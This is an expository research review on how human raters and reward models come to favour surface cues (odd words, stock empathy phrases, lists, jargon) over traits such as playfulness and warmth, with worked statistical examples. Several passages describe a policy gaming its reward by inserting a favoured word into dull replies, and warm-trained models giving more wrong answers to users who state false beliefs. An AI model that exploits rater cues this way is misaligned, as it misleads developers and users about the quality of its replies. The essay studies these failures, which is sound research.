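Comedians sometimes build jokes from words they consider funny in themselves. In Neil Simon's play *The Sunshine Boys*, which Gultchin and colleagues quote, the veteran performer Willie says that words with a k in them are funny. "Chicken" and "pickle" get a laugh, he says, but "tomato" does not. If a joke's funniness were the sum of its words' funniness, adding more of these words would make it funnier.

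Siew, Engelthaler and Hills first tested this idea on pairs of words, in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Here’s why phrases like “rowdy bowels” and “moose ooze” seem funny*. For example, "cage" is not particularly funny and "cabbage" is only slightly funnier, but they consider "cabbage cage" funnier than either word.

In the first experiment, visitors to a website classified word pairs as humorous or humourless, giving 55,100 judgements over about two and a half years. People were more likely to find a pair funny if its words were rare, concrete and emotionally arousing, and less likely if the words suggested dominance or threat. They were also more likely to find a pair funny if its words had unrelated meanings, as in "crab ghetto" but not "insult nickname", or if they sounded alike, as in "moose ooze".

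The second experiment used 732 new pairs, which 32 participants saw four at a time, picking the funniest and the least funny of each four. "Polka hooker", "playboy parrot" and "penis weasel" ranked highest, and "gnome bone" was also in the top ten. "Sell bargain" and "conserve health" ranked lowest. Similar sounds again made pairs funnier, but this time the researchers found no significant effect of unrelated meanings, so the evidence that a clash of meanings makes a pair funny is weaker than the evidence for similar sounds. A list of single-word ratings contains no information about how two words sound together or whether their meanings clash.

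The humour ratings of single words did not help predict how funny people found whole jokes. In *What makes a joke funny*, Engelthaler and Hills applied their humour norms for words to jokes from Jester, a database of jokes with funniness ratings. They used multiple regression, which estimates the contribution of each property while holding the others constant. The best predictors were the length of the joke and the arousal of its words. Longer jokes and jokes with less arousing words tended to have higher ratings. Engelthaler and Hills conclude that the humour of a joke probably comes from its broader meaning.

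A word's effect on humour in one setting can be a poor guide to its effect in another. Arousal, for example, had almost no relation to the funniness of single words, but more arousing words went with more humour in word pairs and less in jokes. A scorer that had learned from word pairs to reward exciting words would score jokes wrongly.

The joke study compared different jokes with one another, so it does not prove Willie wrong. A comedian who chooses "pickle" over "tomato" is comparing two versions of the same line, and the funnier word might improve that line even if jokes full of funny words are no better on average. To test Willie's advice, people would have to rate versions of the same joke that differ only in the word substituted.

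The joke study gives a reason not to assume that the norms for single words apply to people rating chatbot replies. Someone who rates an isolated word has nothing else to judge, and Engelthaler and Hills told their participants not to think about it for long. Gultchin and colleagues did not let people answer that none of the words was funny in their last two rounds. These tasks show that people share associations between words and humour, but not whether they use those associations when reading a longer text.

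A rater comparing two replies can also consider the joke, its timing and the quality of the advice. People who rated the Jester jokes apparently relied on such things, since the funniness of the individual words had no measurable effect on their ratings. But those texts were all written as jokes, whereas many chatbot replies are explanations with little or no humour. A rater asked which of two explanations is more playful may have little to go on besides an odd word.

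## How raters come to judge warmth and playfulness by a few cues

Psychologists have two well-developed accounts of how people judge a quality that is hard to assess directly, such as playfulness. In one, the rater answers an easier question without noticing. In the other, the rater infers playfulness from several visible signs, each unreliable. Under both accounts, an odd word should influence the rater's choice, but the accounts differ on whether that is a mistake and what would correct it.

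### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002/2012) argue that people often deal with a hard question by answering an easier one, which they call attribute substitution. Kahneman (2018) defines it as assessing a related attribute that comes to mind more readily than the one asked about. For example, people asked what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily they can think of ones that ended quickly.

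In one experiment, participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who was orderly, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled their typical students. A second estimated how many students each field had, and a third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers gave the third group reasons to distrust the sketch, so they should have favoured the larger fields. Instead, their average rankings had a 0.97 correlation with the resemblance rankings, even though Tom most resembled students in the smaller fields. They had apparently judged resemblance when asked about likelihood.

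A rater who does the same with chatbot replies is asked which reply is more playful but answers a question like "Which has the sillier word?" If the choice is between the earlier joke about apps that sit up all night and the plain reply that ends "you raccoon", this rater may well choose the plain reply. The Tom W. design suggests a direct test. One group would pick the more playful reply in each pair, and another would pick the reply with the sillier word. If both groups picked the same replies, even in pairs where the other reply had the better joke, substitution would be a good explanation.

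People can also answer a question by substituting their answer to an earlier one. In a survey that Kahneman describes, students were asked how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. Their answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Similarly, raters who are asked about emoji before warmth could rely more on emoji when they rate warmth.

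Raters can also substitute how much they like a reply for the trait they were asked to judge. People ranked 37 public causes in much the same order whether they were asked about importance, donations, political support or moral satisfaction, and Kahneman attributes all four rankings to one emotional reaction. A rater who finds a reply pleasant might likewise give it high marks for warmth, playfulness and helpfulness.

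According to Kahneman, people who make a substitution "simply fail to notice" it, and they revise or abandon the answer once they do. If a rater has made a substitution, pointing out the odd word should therefore change their choice. If it does not, the rater may have been answering the question as they understood it. Kahneman considers this explanation for judgments of probability and thinks it very unlikely that educated people take the word to mean similarity. The explanation is harder to dismiss for playfulness, which has no agreed definition, so a rater could sincerely believe that a silly word makes a reply playful.

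### Inferring a quality from several cues

The second account is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a hidden quality produces many visible cues, and a judge combines them into one judgement. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) quotes the comparison behind the name, in which the cues scatter like rays from a light source and the judge brings them together as a convex lens focuses light. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of someone predicting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall, both imperfect indicators.

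Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, separates a cue's ecological validity (its correlation with the hidden quality) from its utilisation (how much the judge relies on it). A well-adjusted judge relies most on the most valid cues. Brunswik thought people probably rely on a cue more than its validity justifies in many social stereotypes.

Suppose a rater judges playfulness by giving a reply 3 points for a joke, 2 for an odd word such as "raccoon" and 1 for an exclamation mark (the numbers are invented). If two replies are otherwise plain, the one that mentions a raccoon wins. The joke about the apps beats a plain reply with "raccoon" by 3 points to 2, but only ties with "you raccoon!", which also scores 3. If people who mention raccoons are usually being playful, it is sensible to give the word some weight, and the rater's only mistake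 is giving it too much.

A cue can also stop being a reliable sign of a trait after raters have learned to trust it. Wolf notes that cues can be artificial. A policy rewarded for playfulness can add the word "raccoon" to any reply, and the word then hardly distinguishes playful replies from dull ones. Raters who learned the cue from human writing may still trust it.

Brunswik tested how well people judge character from photographs. He had 25 students rate 46 soldiers they had never met for intelligence, energy, likability and good looks, then compared their ratings with those the soldiers, who knew one another well, gave each other. The students' ratings of intelligence were practically unrelated to the soldiers' ratings, and those of energy and likability correlated with them at only about 0.35. Yet the students' ratings of different traits correlated with one another at roughly 0.6 to 0.85,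 while in the soldiers' ratings no other trait correlated with intelligence above 0.28. The students had evidently formed a general impression of each face and used it to rate every trait.

The lens model also predicts that a judge who loses one cue will rely on others. Brunswik reports an experiment in which ten people judged the sizes of objects at different distances while the experimenter removed distance cues one by one. With one eye covered, accuracy fell from 0.88 in normal conditions to 0.74 in twilight and 0.52 in a darkroom. It fell to 0.15 only when a chin rest also stopped participants from moving their heads. Raters who see replies without emoji might similarly start to judge warmth by exclamation marks.

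### What averaging does to a shared cue

Developers usually pool labels from many raters, and pooling changes which influences matter most. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that ten raters score replies for playfulness. Each gives a weight of 1 to a private taste, such as puns or mock-formal language, and a weight of 0.3 to one cue they all share, such as the word "goblin". Their average score for a reply is then

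average = 0.1t₁ + 0.1t₂ + … + 0.1t₁₀ + 0.3c

where t₁ to t₁₀ measure how well the reply suits each private taste and c measures the shared cue. Each taste now has a weight of only 0.1, because nine of the ten raters are indifferent to it. The cue keeps its full 0.3. It counts three times as much as any one taste, although every rater cared more about something else.

The ten tastes still matter in combination. If the tastes and the cue all vary independently and by the same amount, the cue accounts for 8% of the variation in a single rater's scores, 47% in the average of ten raters and 90% in the average of a hundred. In this example, hiring more raters makes the average more consistent by making it depend more on "goblin".

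Averaging preserves anything that raters share, including a genuine sense of the trait. If all ten raters also gave actual wit a weight of 0.6, wit would keep that weight in the average and count twice as much as the cue. Averaging does harm mainly when raters agree more about the cue than about the trait. Humour may well be such a case, given how much people differ in their favourite funny words. Another group of raters may share a different cue, which is a reason to compare the rubrics recovered from different groups.

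Brunswik's photograph study shows a mild version of the effect. The correlation between judged intelligence and judged likability rose from an average of 0.57 for individual students to 0.62 when their ratings were pooled, although the soldiers' own ratings hardly supported this association. Pooling can also improve accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Hollingworth, which Brunswik cites, ten people judged intelligence from photographs with an average accuracy of 0.19, while the pooled judgements of two groups of 25 averaged 0.51. But Hollingworth used only 20 photographs, and in Brunswik's larger set the accuracy of pooled intelligence ratings stayed between 0 and 0.1.

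### What raters respond to in empathic replies

Much of the evidence on how people judge warmth in chatbot replies comes from studies of empathy. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had people rate replies to posts about everyday troubles, such as work, parenting and relationships. In two studies, with 192 and 202 raters, people consistently rated replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral as more empathic than replies by humans. The models also had distinct, predictable styles of punctuation, emoji and word choice. But their replies differed from the human ones in other ways too, so the higher ratings do not show that raters were responding to these styles.

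Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) say in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that only Lee and colleagues have identified the n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, that best predict perceived empathy. They instead analysed what each part of a reply does, and defined ten tactics: expressing emotion, empowering, validating feelings, giving information, paraphrasing, reappraising the situation, disclosing something personal, giving advice, offering assistance and asking questions.

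Their first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models wrote replies, as did 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields, whom the researchers asked for their best empathic response. Another 500 people rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. Human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the models' averages ranged from 4.14 to 4.20. Length does not explain the difference, because the human replies averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo's and far more than the other two models'.

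Gueorguieva and colleagues then turned each reply into a sequence of tactics and searched for a template that fitted as many sequences as possible. In this template, a reply may start with an expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases the person's situation and validates their feelings, in either order and any number of times. Next, it gives advice and information, along with more paraphrasing. After that, it may alternate more advice with encouragement or reassurance.

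They had built the template from these replies, so they tested it on new ones in a second study. This study used 1,000 other posts and newer models from the same three families. The human replies were top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words.

| Writers | Empathy rating, first study | Replies matching the template, first study | Replies matching the template, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
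| People | 3.71 | 40.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | 4.18 | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1, then Llama 3.3 | 4.14 | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, then Qwen 3 | 4.20 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The template covered between 81% and 92% of the tactics in the model replies that matched it. The first study compares models with people more fairly, because both were trying to write an empathic reply. The Reddit commenters in the second study had no such instruction, and 68.2% of them disclosed something about themselves. The models in the first study never did this, and the template doesn't include it, so self-disclosure could explain much of the gap between people and models in the second study. The models also all worked from a single prompt, which may have made their replies more alike.

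The template is a sequence of moves, not a set of words. "Everyone has feelings like this" and "You're not overreacting" are both validation, but share no words. A model could follow the template in every reply without repeating a phrase, and raters could reward the moves without favouring any particular word. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that particular words serve as proxies for a trait.

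Gueorguieva and colleagues also do not show that training on people's ratings produced the template. They did not compare models before and after such training, and the models might have learned the template from human writing. The ratings they report are averages for each writer, so it is also unclear whether replies that fit the template score higher than the same writer's other replies.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) comes closer to testing whether people prefer the recognised ways of showing empathy. In the experiment, 968 people tried to comfort a model playing someone in trouble. Other models scored the conversations, adding points for validating feelings, showing understanding and encouraging the other person to say more, and deducting points for unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and talking about oneself.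 When 150 raters compared pairs of conversations, they judged the higher-scoring one more empathic 51% of the time if the gap was 1 point, 73% if it was 5 and 93% if it was 10.

These moves revealed almost nothing about how empathic the writers considered themselves, since self-reported empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the scores. If empathy means what the writer feels, and self-reports can be trusted, the moves are very poor cues to it. But a developer who wants empathic replies cares about how a reply treats the reader, and paraphrasing someone's trouble accurately is arguably part of treating them well. In that case the moves may be part of the trait itself, as "not" is part of a sentence's meaning. That is harder to argue for a stock phrase like "I'm so sorry to hear that".

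Highly rated replies also tend to be alike. Kumar and colleagues measured each message's novelty as its distance in meaning from the most similar message by another participant, where 0 means identical. Novelty averaged about 0.44 in randomly chosen human conversations, between 0.35 and 0.38 in the top-scoring tenth, and about 0.18 to 0.20 when four language models wrote the comforting messages. We would expect some similarity among people who follow the same good advice, so this does not show that the best scorers were exploiting the raters.

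Only some of the research looks at words directly. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures a text's warmth by comparing the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to it after phrases such as "The friend said" with the probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Texts with higher scores used more personal pronouns, social words and positive language, and less analytical language and fewer long words. Four annotators agreed moderately well about which texts were warm, and the measure separated the texts they called warm from the others. A scorer can therefore partly match human judgements of warmth by using ordinary words like "you". But the word counts are only correlated with GPT-2's estimate, so changing the pronouns in a cold reply might not make people find it warmer.

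### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used the same measure to check whether they had made models warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies as if a close friend were speaking, while preserving the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

The rewriting instructions barred emojis and most greetings, and limited fillers such as "Oh" and "you know". They encouraged other cues, including contractions, an inclusive "we", reassurance, and validation of the person's feelings. The published sample replies from the trained models still contain stock openings, such as "I totally get where you're coming from!" and "I'm so glad you reached out". The samples are too few to show how common such openings were, but they suggest that limiting a few familiar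 cues leaves many others available.

Warmth training also made the models less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues report a headline increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The average effect in their statistical analysis was smaller, at 7.43 points. The gap between warm and original models was larger when users expressed sadness (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points).

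Two of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten to be cold. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so the training procedure alone does not explain the errors. Reply length does not explain them either, since the effect of warmth remained almost as large after the researchers controlled for length. Training for warmth can evidently change much more than vocabulary, and deleting "I'm so glad you reached out" from a warm model's reply would not correct a wrong diagnosis. However, the experiment involved no raters or rewards, so it cannot show whether people who choose warm replies also favour the errors.

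### Liking a cue or mistaking it for the trait

Raters may like these cues. Someone who enjoys goblins and knows that they add nothing to the wit of a reply may still choose the reply with a goblin. That choice would be a reasonable answer to "Which do you prefer?", but developers who asked "Which is more playful?" will misread it as a judgement of playfulness. Liking goblins can also lead raters to misjudge which reply is more playful, if they go by their pleasure at the goblin instead of judging the whole reply.

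Preference data suggest that people don't simply like warm language. Across more than 400,000 examples, Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to prefer less human-like replies, and human-like language was strongly associated with warmth. In a smaller user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies wordier and less informative. But these people were not judging warmth, and a rater could choose the reply with "happy to help" as the warmer one and still prefer to receive the one without it.

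Raters can tell some related qualities apart. In an experiment in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), instructing a model to write empathically raised all three measured aspects of perceived empathy but made the text seem less human. A general liking for the style would probably have raised both judgements.

A researcher could test whether raters like a phrase or mistake it for warmth by adding "I'm so glad you reached out" to one of two identical replies. One group of raters would say which reply they would rather receive. A second would quickly choose the warmer reply, and a third would choose the warmer one after discussing what the phrase contributes. If the phrase increased preference but not judged warmth, raters would simply like it. If it increased judged warmth only among the quick raters, they would have mistaken it for warmth. If it increased judged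 warmth in both the second and third groups, those raters would apparently consider the phrase part of what makes a reply warm, and the developer would have to decide whether to accept their definition.

The same raters should also see the phrase many times, because a phrase that seems warm once may seem mechanical by the tenth reply. A test that shows each rater a single pair would not detect this change. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may not notice the models' predictable cadence at first but will after several conversations.

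The test needs many different replies as well as many raters. Brunswik complained that psychologists sampled their judges carefully but hardly sampled the things being judged. In the most extreme case he cites, another psychologist had offered a newspaper report as proof that nobody can judge character from appearance. The report described a crowd that failed to tell a railway president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. The claim therefore rested on judgments of only two people, however large the crowd was.

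## How a reward model learns the cue in place of the trait

A reward model has to infer from the raters' choices alone what the chosen replies have in common. Suppose that in 200 preference pairs exactly one of the two replies contains the word "raccoon", and that raters prefer that reply in 120 of them. (All the raccoon numbers in this section are hypothetical.) A reward model that takes only the word into account has one quantity to fit, the number of points w that it adds to a reply for containing the word. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reply with the word should then win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w)). The best fit makes this probability equal to the observed 60%, so

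w = ln(120/80) = 0.405

The model adds 0.405 points wherever the word "raccoon" appears, whether the text is a joke about a raccoon or instructions for keeping raccoons out of an attic.

With 200 pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval for w runs from 0.12 to 0.69. With 20,000 pairs in the same proportions, it would narrow to between 0.38 and 0.43. The extra data would make the estimate of the bonus more precise, but it wouldn't make the bonus smaller.

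### Why it matters that the trait is abstract

A real reward model processes the whole reply, so it could in principle learn that raters were choosing playful replies, which happened to mention raccoons more often. Suppose that raters ignore raccoons and pick the more playful reply 70% of the time. The reply that mentions raccoons is the more playful one in 150 of the 200 pairs and wins 105 of those. It also wins 15 of the 50 pairs where it is less playful, which gives the same total of 120 wins. A model that always identifies the more playful reply correctly can fit these results exactly by giving that reply a lead of 0.85 points, with no points for the word.

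Suppose that the model identifies the more playful reply only 70% of the time and that its mistakes are random. Replies with the word win 65% of the pairs in which the model classifies them as more playful, and 52.5% of the others. The best fit then gives 0.36 points for the word and 0.26 for the model's judgement of playfulness. The word regains most of its 0.405 points, although no rater cared about it.

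The same thing happens when the trait and the cue vary by degrees. Let each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let p be the correlation between them. The model's reading of the trait is the true value plus random error, and the reliability q is the share of the reading's variance that comes from the trait. If the target depends on the trait alone, the best least-squares prediction is

prediction = [p(1 − q) / (1 − qp²)] × cue + [q(1 − p²) / (1 − qp²)] × reading

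With a correlation of 0.5 between trait and cue, the weights are as follows.

| Reliability of the reading (q) | Weight on the cue | Weight on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The cue has no effect of its own in any row. It gains weight because it carries information about the trait that the reading lacks. The last two columns somewhat exaggerate the contrast, since an unreliable reading varies more than the cue. At a reliability of 0.2, a change of one standard deviation in the cue moves the prediction by 0.42, while one in the reading moves it by 0.35. By this fairer measure, the cue moves the prediction more than the reading does once reliability falls below 0.25.

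A reward model can detect the word "raccoon" almost without error. It probably detects playfulness much less reliably, because playfulness depends on timing, context and what the reader expects. The model is therefore more likely to learn a cue in place of an abstract trait than in place of something like the correctness of a sum. How reliably a given reward model detects playfulness has to be measured, but one that recognises jokes well should rely less on the word.

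Random mistakes by raters do not have this effect. In the example, raters chose the less playful reply 30% of the time, and a model that measured playfulness perfectly still gave the word no weight. Hiring more raters to average out their mistakes would therefore not stop a model that measures playfulness poorly from using the word.

Statisticians call the problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left it at 0.33. A false link of this kind appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats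 of the simulation. False findings were more common with larger samples, because the leftover correlation was easier to detect.

Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that when only the control variable contains error, the false association always shrinks as reliability improves. A reward model is closer to this case, because it has trouble measuring the trait but not detecting the word. This suggests that measuring the trait slightly better would weaken the false association. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues trace that result to the assumption that both variables contain equal amounts of error.

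The cue also improves the model's predictions. If the reading has a reliability of 0.2 and the cue has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait, the reading alone explains 20% of the variation in the trait, while the reading and the cue together explain 37%. A developer who tests the reward model on new pairs from the same source will see the cue as an improvement.

### Two routes to spurious reliance

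In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their analysis covers any number of features, which they divide into those that determine a reply's quality and spurious ones that only correlate with raters' choices.

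The analysis assumes a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of a reply's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant shared by all replies to the prompt. Training can change the weights but not the features. Under this assumption, DPO fits the weights in the same way as a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum, so the result also applies to reward models of that form. The analysis also assumes that score differences are small, so a straight line can approximate the curved Bradley–Terry formula.

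*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, summarises the two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. The feature may be more common in winning replies than in losing ones, which is a direct average difference. It may also correlate with features that matter and pick up some of their predictive power, which is called leakage.

With one trait and one cue, the general solution reduces to something that can be worked out by hand. For each pair, score the cue +1 if the winning reply has it and −1 if the losing reply does, and score the trait +1 or −1 according to which reply has more of it. Call the average cue score a, the average trait score b, and the average of their product k. Then, with DPO's scaling constant set to 1,

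weight on the cue ≈ 2(a − kb) / (1 − k²)

In the raccoon pairs, a is 0.2 because the reply with the word won 120 times and lost 80. For a model that measures playfulness perfectly, b is 0.4 and k is 0.5, so a − kb is zero and the word gets no weight. For the model that is right 70% of the time, b falls to 0.16 and k to 0.2. The formula then gives the word a weight of 0.35, close to the exact figure of 0.36.

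The theorem states that the weight is "generically" different from zero if the cue has either an average difference or a correlation with the trait. It says "generically" because the two terms can cancel, as they do when raters judge only the trait and the model reads it perfectly. In this simple case, leakage alone would make the model penalise raccoons if a were zero and b and k were positive. A word becomes a lexical proxy here only when texts containing it win more often than the word's link with the model's reading of the trait would predict. That can happen because the reading is poor or because raters favour the word itself.

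Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar result for linear regression. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the model's expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights creates reliance, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread across correlated features. If a trait and a cue always coincided, two weights of 0.5 would predict as well as a single weight of 1, with half the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on data from the same source leaves the model with positive reliance on the spurious feature. They find that one type of model with far more parameters than training examples behaves as if it had such a penalty even when none was added.

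More data from the same source does not remove the average difference or the correlation. Both are properties of the people who wrote and rated the replies, so ten times as many pairs would only make the estimates of them more precise. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that does not. The second part arises when the link between the cue and quality changes, as when a policy starts adding raccoons to dull replies.

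The researchers tested this on a small neural network, which did not satisfy the log-linear assumption. When they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time. Their blog post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports that accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

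They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. It had therefore learned something about what makes a hotel good, because it would have scored far below 50% in the reversed test if it had relied on the irrelevant details alone. A correlation of 0.99 is also much stronger than any likely link between one word and playfulness. The researchers propose training on ties as a remedy.

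Spurious correlations do not always do this much damage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods, including DPO, on synthetic tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Performance often, but not always, fell as the training data became more spurious.

### Simplicity bias

The reliability formula describes the result of fitting, but the order in which a network learns features may also favour the cue. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn easy features first, sometimes to the exclusion of harder ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each example placed a handwritten digit beside a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half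 was enough to classify the example. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs did not change their predictions. Using larger networks or several standard remedies did not reduce this reliance.

The digit predicted the answer perfectly, so using the photograph could not improve the networks' predictions. A word that wins 60% of the time leaves room for improvement. In Bradley–Terry fitting, each pair pushes on the model in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. This probability starts at 50%. After the model has learned the 0.405 bonus, it is 40% for the 120 pairs the word won and 60% for the 80 it lost. The average is 48%, so almost all the pressure to learn something better remains. Still, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias could hurt performance even when the simpler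 feature was less predictive.

A theorem in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, gives a condition under which the network learns the cue faster at the start of training:

cue strength × (2α − 1) > trait strength

α is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the right answer, and a feature's strength is, roughly, how much learning from one example through that feature changes the network's output on others. If the same condition held for preference pairs, and the reply with the word won 60% of the time, the word would have to be more than five times as strong as the trait to get ahead. If that reply won 90% of the time, the word would have to be only 1.25 times as strong. While the cue is ahead, the model gets worse on the examples where the cue misleads, which here would be the 80 pairs in which the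 reply with the word lost.

The proof concerns classification. It assumes an extremely wide network, with separate parts for the cue and the trait, whose output averages zero before training. It covers only the start of training, so the trait may catch up later. Fazla and Hashemi also treat the two strengths as unknown, and without a way to measure them, we cannot tell whether a real reward model meets the condition.

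A recurring word is also simple in another sense. Bombari and Mondelli link a feature's simplicity to how concentrated its variation is in a few consistent patterns, such as the blue background behind most pictures of boats. When they altered the backgrounds to spread this variation more evenly, the model relied less on the backgrounds. The word "raccoon" is the same string every time, whereas two playful replies may share no words.

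There is some evidence of simplicity bias in transformers, the kind of network that language models use. *Sometimes less is more* describes work on parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on. No single switch gives any information about the answer, so parity is an extreme version of a quality that no single word determines. The bias towards simple rules was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn parity.

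*Position* (2026) reports that language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, and that the models soon learn which words tend to follow one another. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model well past this stage, so it may not learn from preference pairs in the same order. The paper also suggests that the bias may actually be towards patterns that are disproportionately common in the data. If so, a stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" would be more likely than a rare word such as "raccoon" to become a proxy for the trait.

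*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the bias as a trade-off that depends on the amount of data. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description includes the rule, which has a fixed length, and whatever the rule fails to predict, which grows with every example. Suppose that describing playfulness takes 2,000 bits more than describing a preference for raccoons, but saves 0.04 bits per pair because it predicts the labels better. Playfulness then gives the shorter total description only after 50,000 pairs. The learner needs more pairs if the trait is more complex or has a smaller advantage in prediction.

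This is compatible with the finding that more data does not help, because the two results assume different learners. A log-linear model can only reweight fixed features, whereas the learner that Marty and colleagues describe can adopt a better account of the trait once it has enough data to justify the added complexity. In the reliability formula, more data may improve the model's reading of the trait, but the weight on the cue stays the same unless that reading changes.

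More data can also have the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues predict that with enough examples a learner will adopt complicated cues that hold only in data from particular sources. For a reward model, such a cue might be the style of one group of writers whose replies tended to win. In tests on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, networks switched between features in the predicted order.

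### Evidence from general reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what reward models learn in practice, but they studied general preference models, which judge overall quality rather than a trait such as playfulness, and they did not test individual words. Of the five features they studied (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), jargon is the closest to a cue based on particular words because it concerns word choice.

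For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature, using RATE's double-rewriting method. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. For vagueness, the researchers did the judging themselves because the questions were about language-processing research. They then gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and to three LLM judges that newer models have since replaced.

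One study measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the reply with more of a feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from that of the human majority. The reward models preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the reply with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as often.

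The average miscalibration was 39.4%. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and was 12.6% for lists. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the reward models chose the more agreeable reply only slightly less often than people did. Reward models and people can therefore choose the agreeable reply at similar rates while disagreeing about many individual pairs. The LLM judges chose the agreeable reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

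Some of this disagreement would remain even with an ideal model, because the human judges often disagreed with one another and the formula for miscalibration counts a tie as a vote against the altered reply. Vagueness is also a doubtful example of a spurious feature, because a vaguer reply usually contains less information, which is a good reason to mark it down.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs of replies from the Skywork data. The original raters chose the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one reply was a list, and the reply with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained jargon. By the same calculation as for "raccoon", a model that scored replies on these features alone would add 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

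The jargon figures fit the idea that a reward model learns to favour a cue because it often appears alongside the trait. In ordinary replies, jargon probably tends to come with expertise, and the reply with more jargon wins 54.4% of the time. When rewriting adds jargon without adding expertise, people mostly reject the result, but the reward models still choose it 47.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the questions and raters were different. It also does not show the models exaggerating the pattern in their training data, as the paper suggests they may, because they chose jargon less often than it won in that data.

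The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply, and retrained the models to prefer the original winner. Most features needed between 500 and 1,000 such pairs. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
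|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

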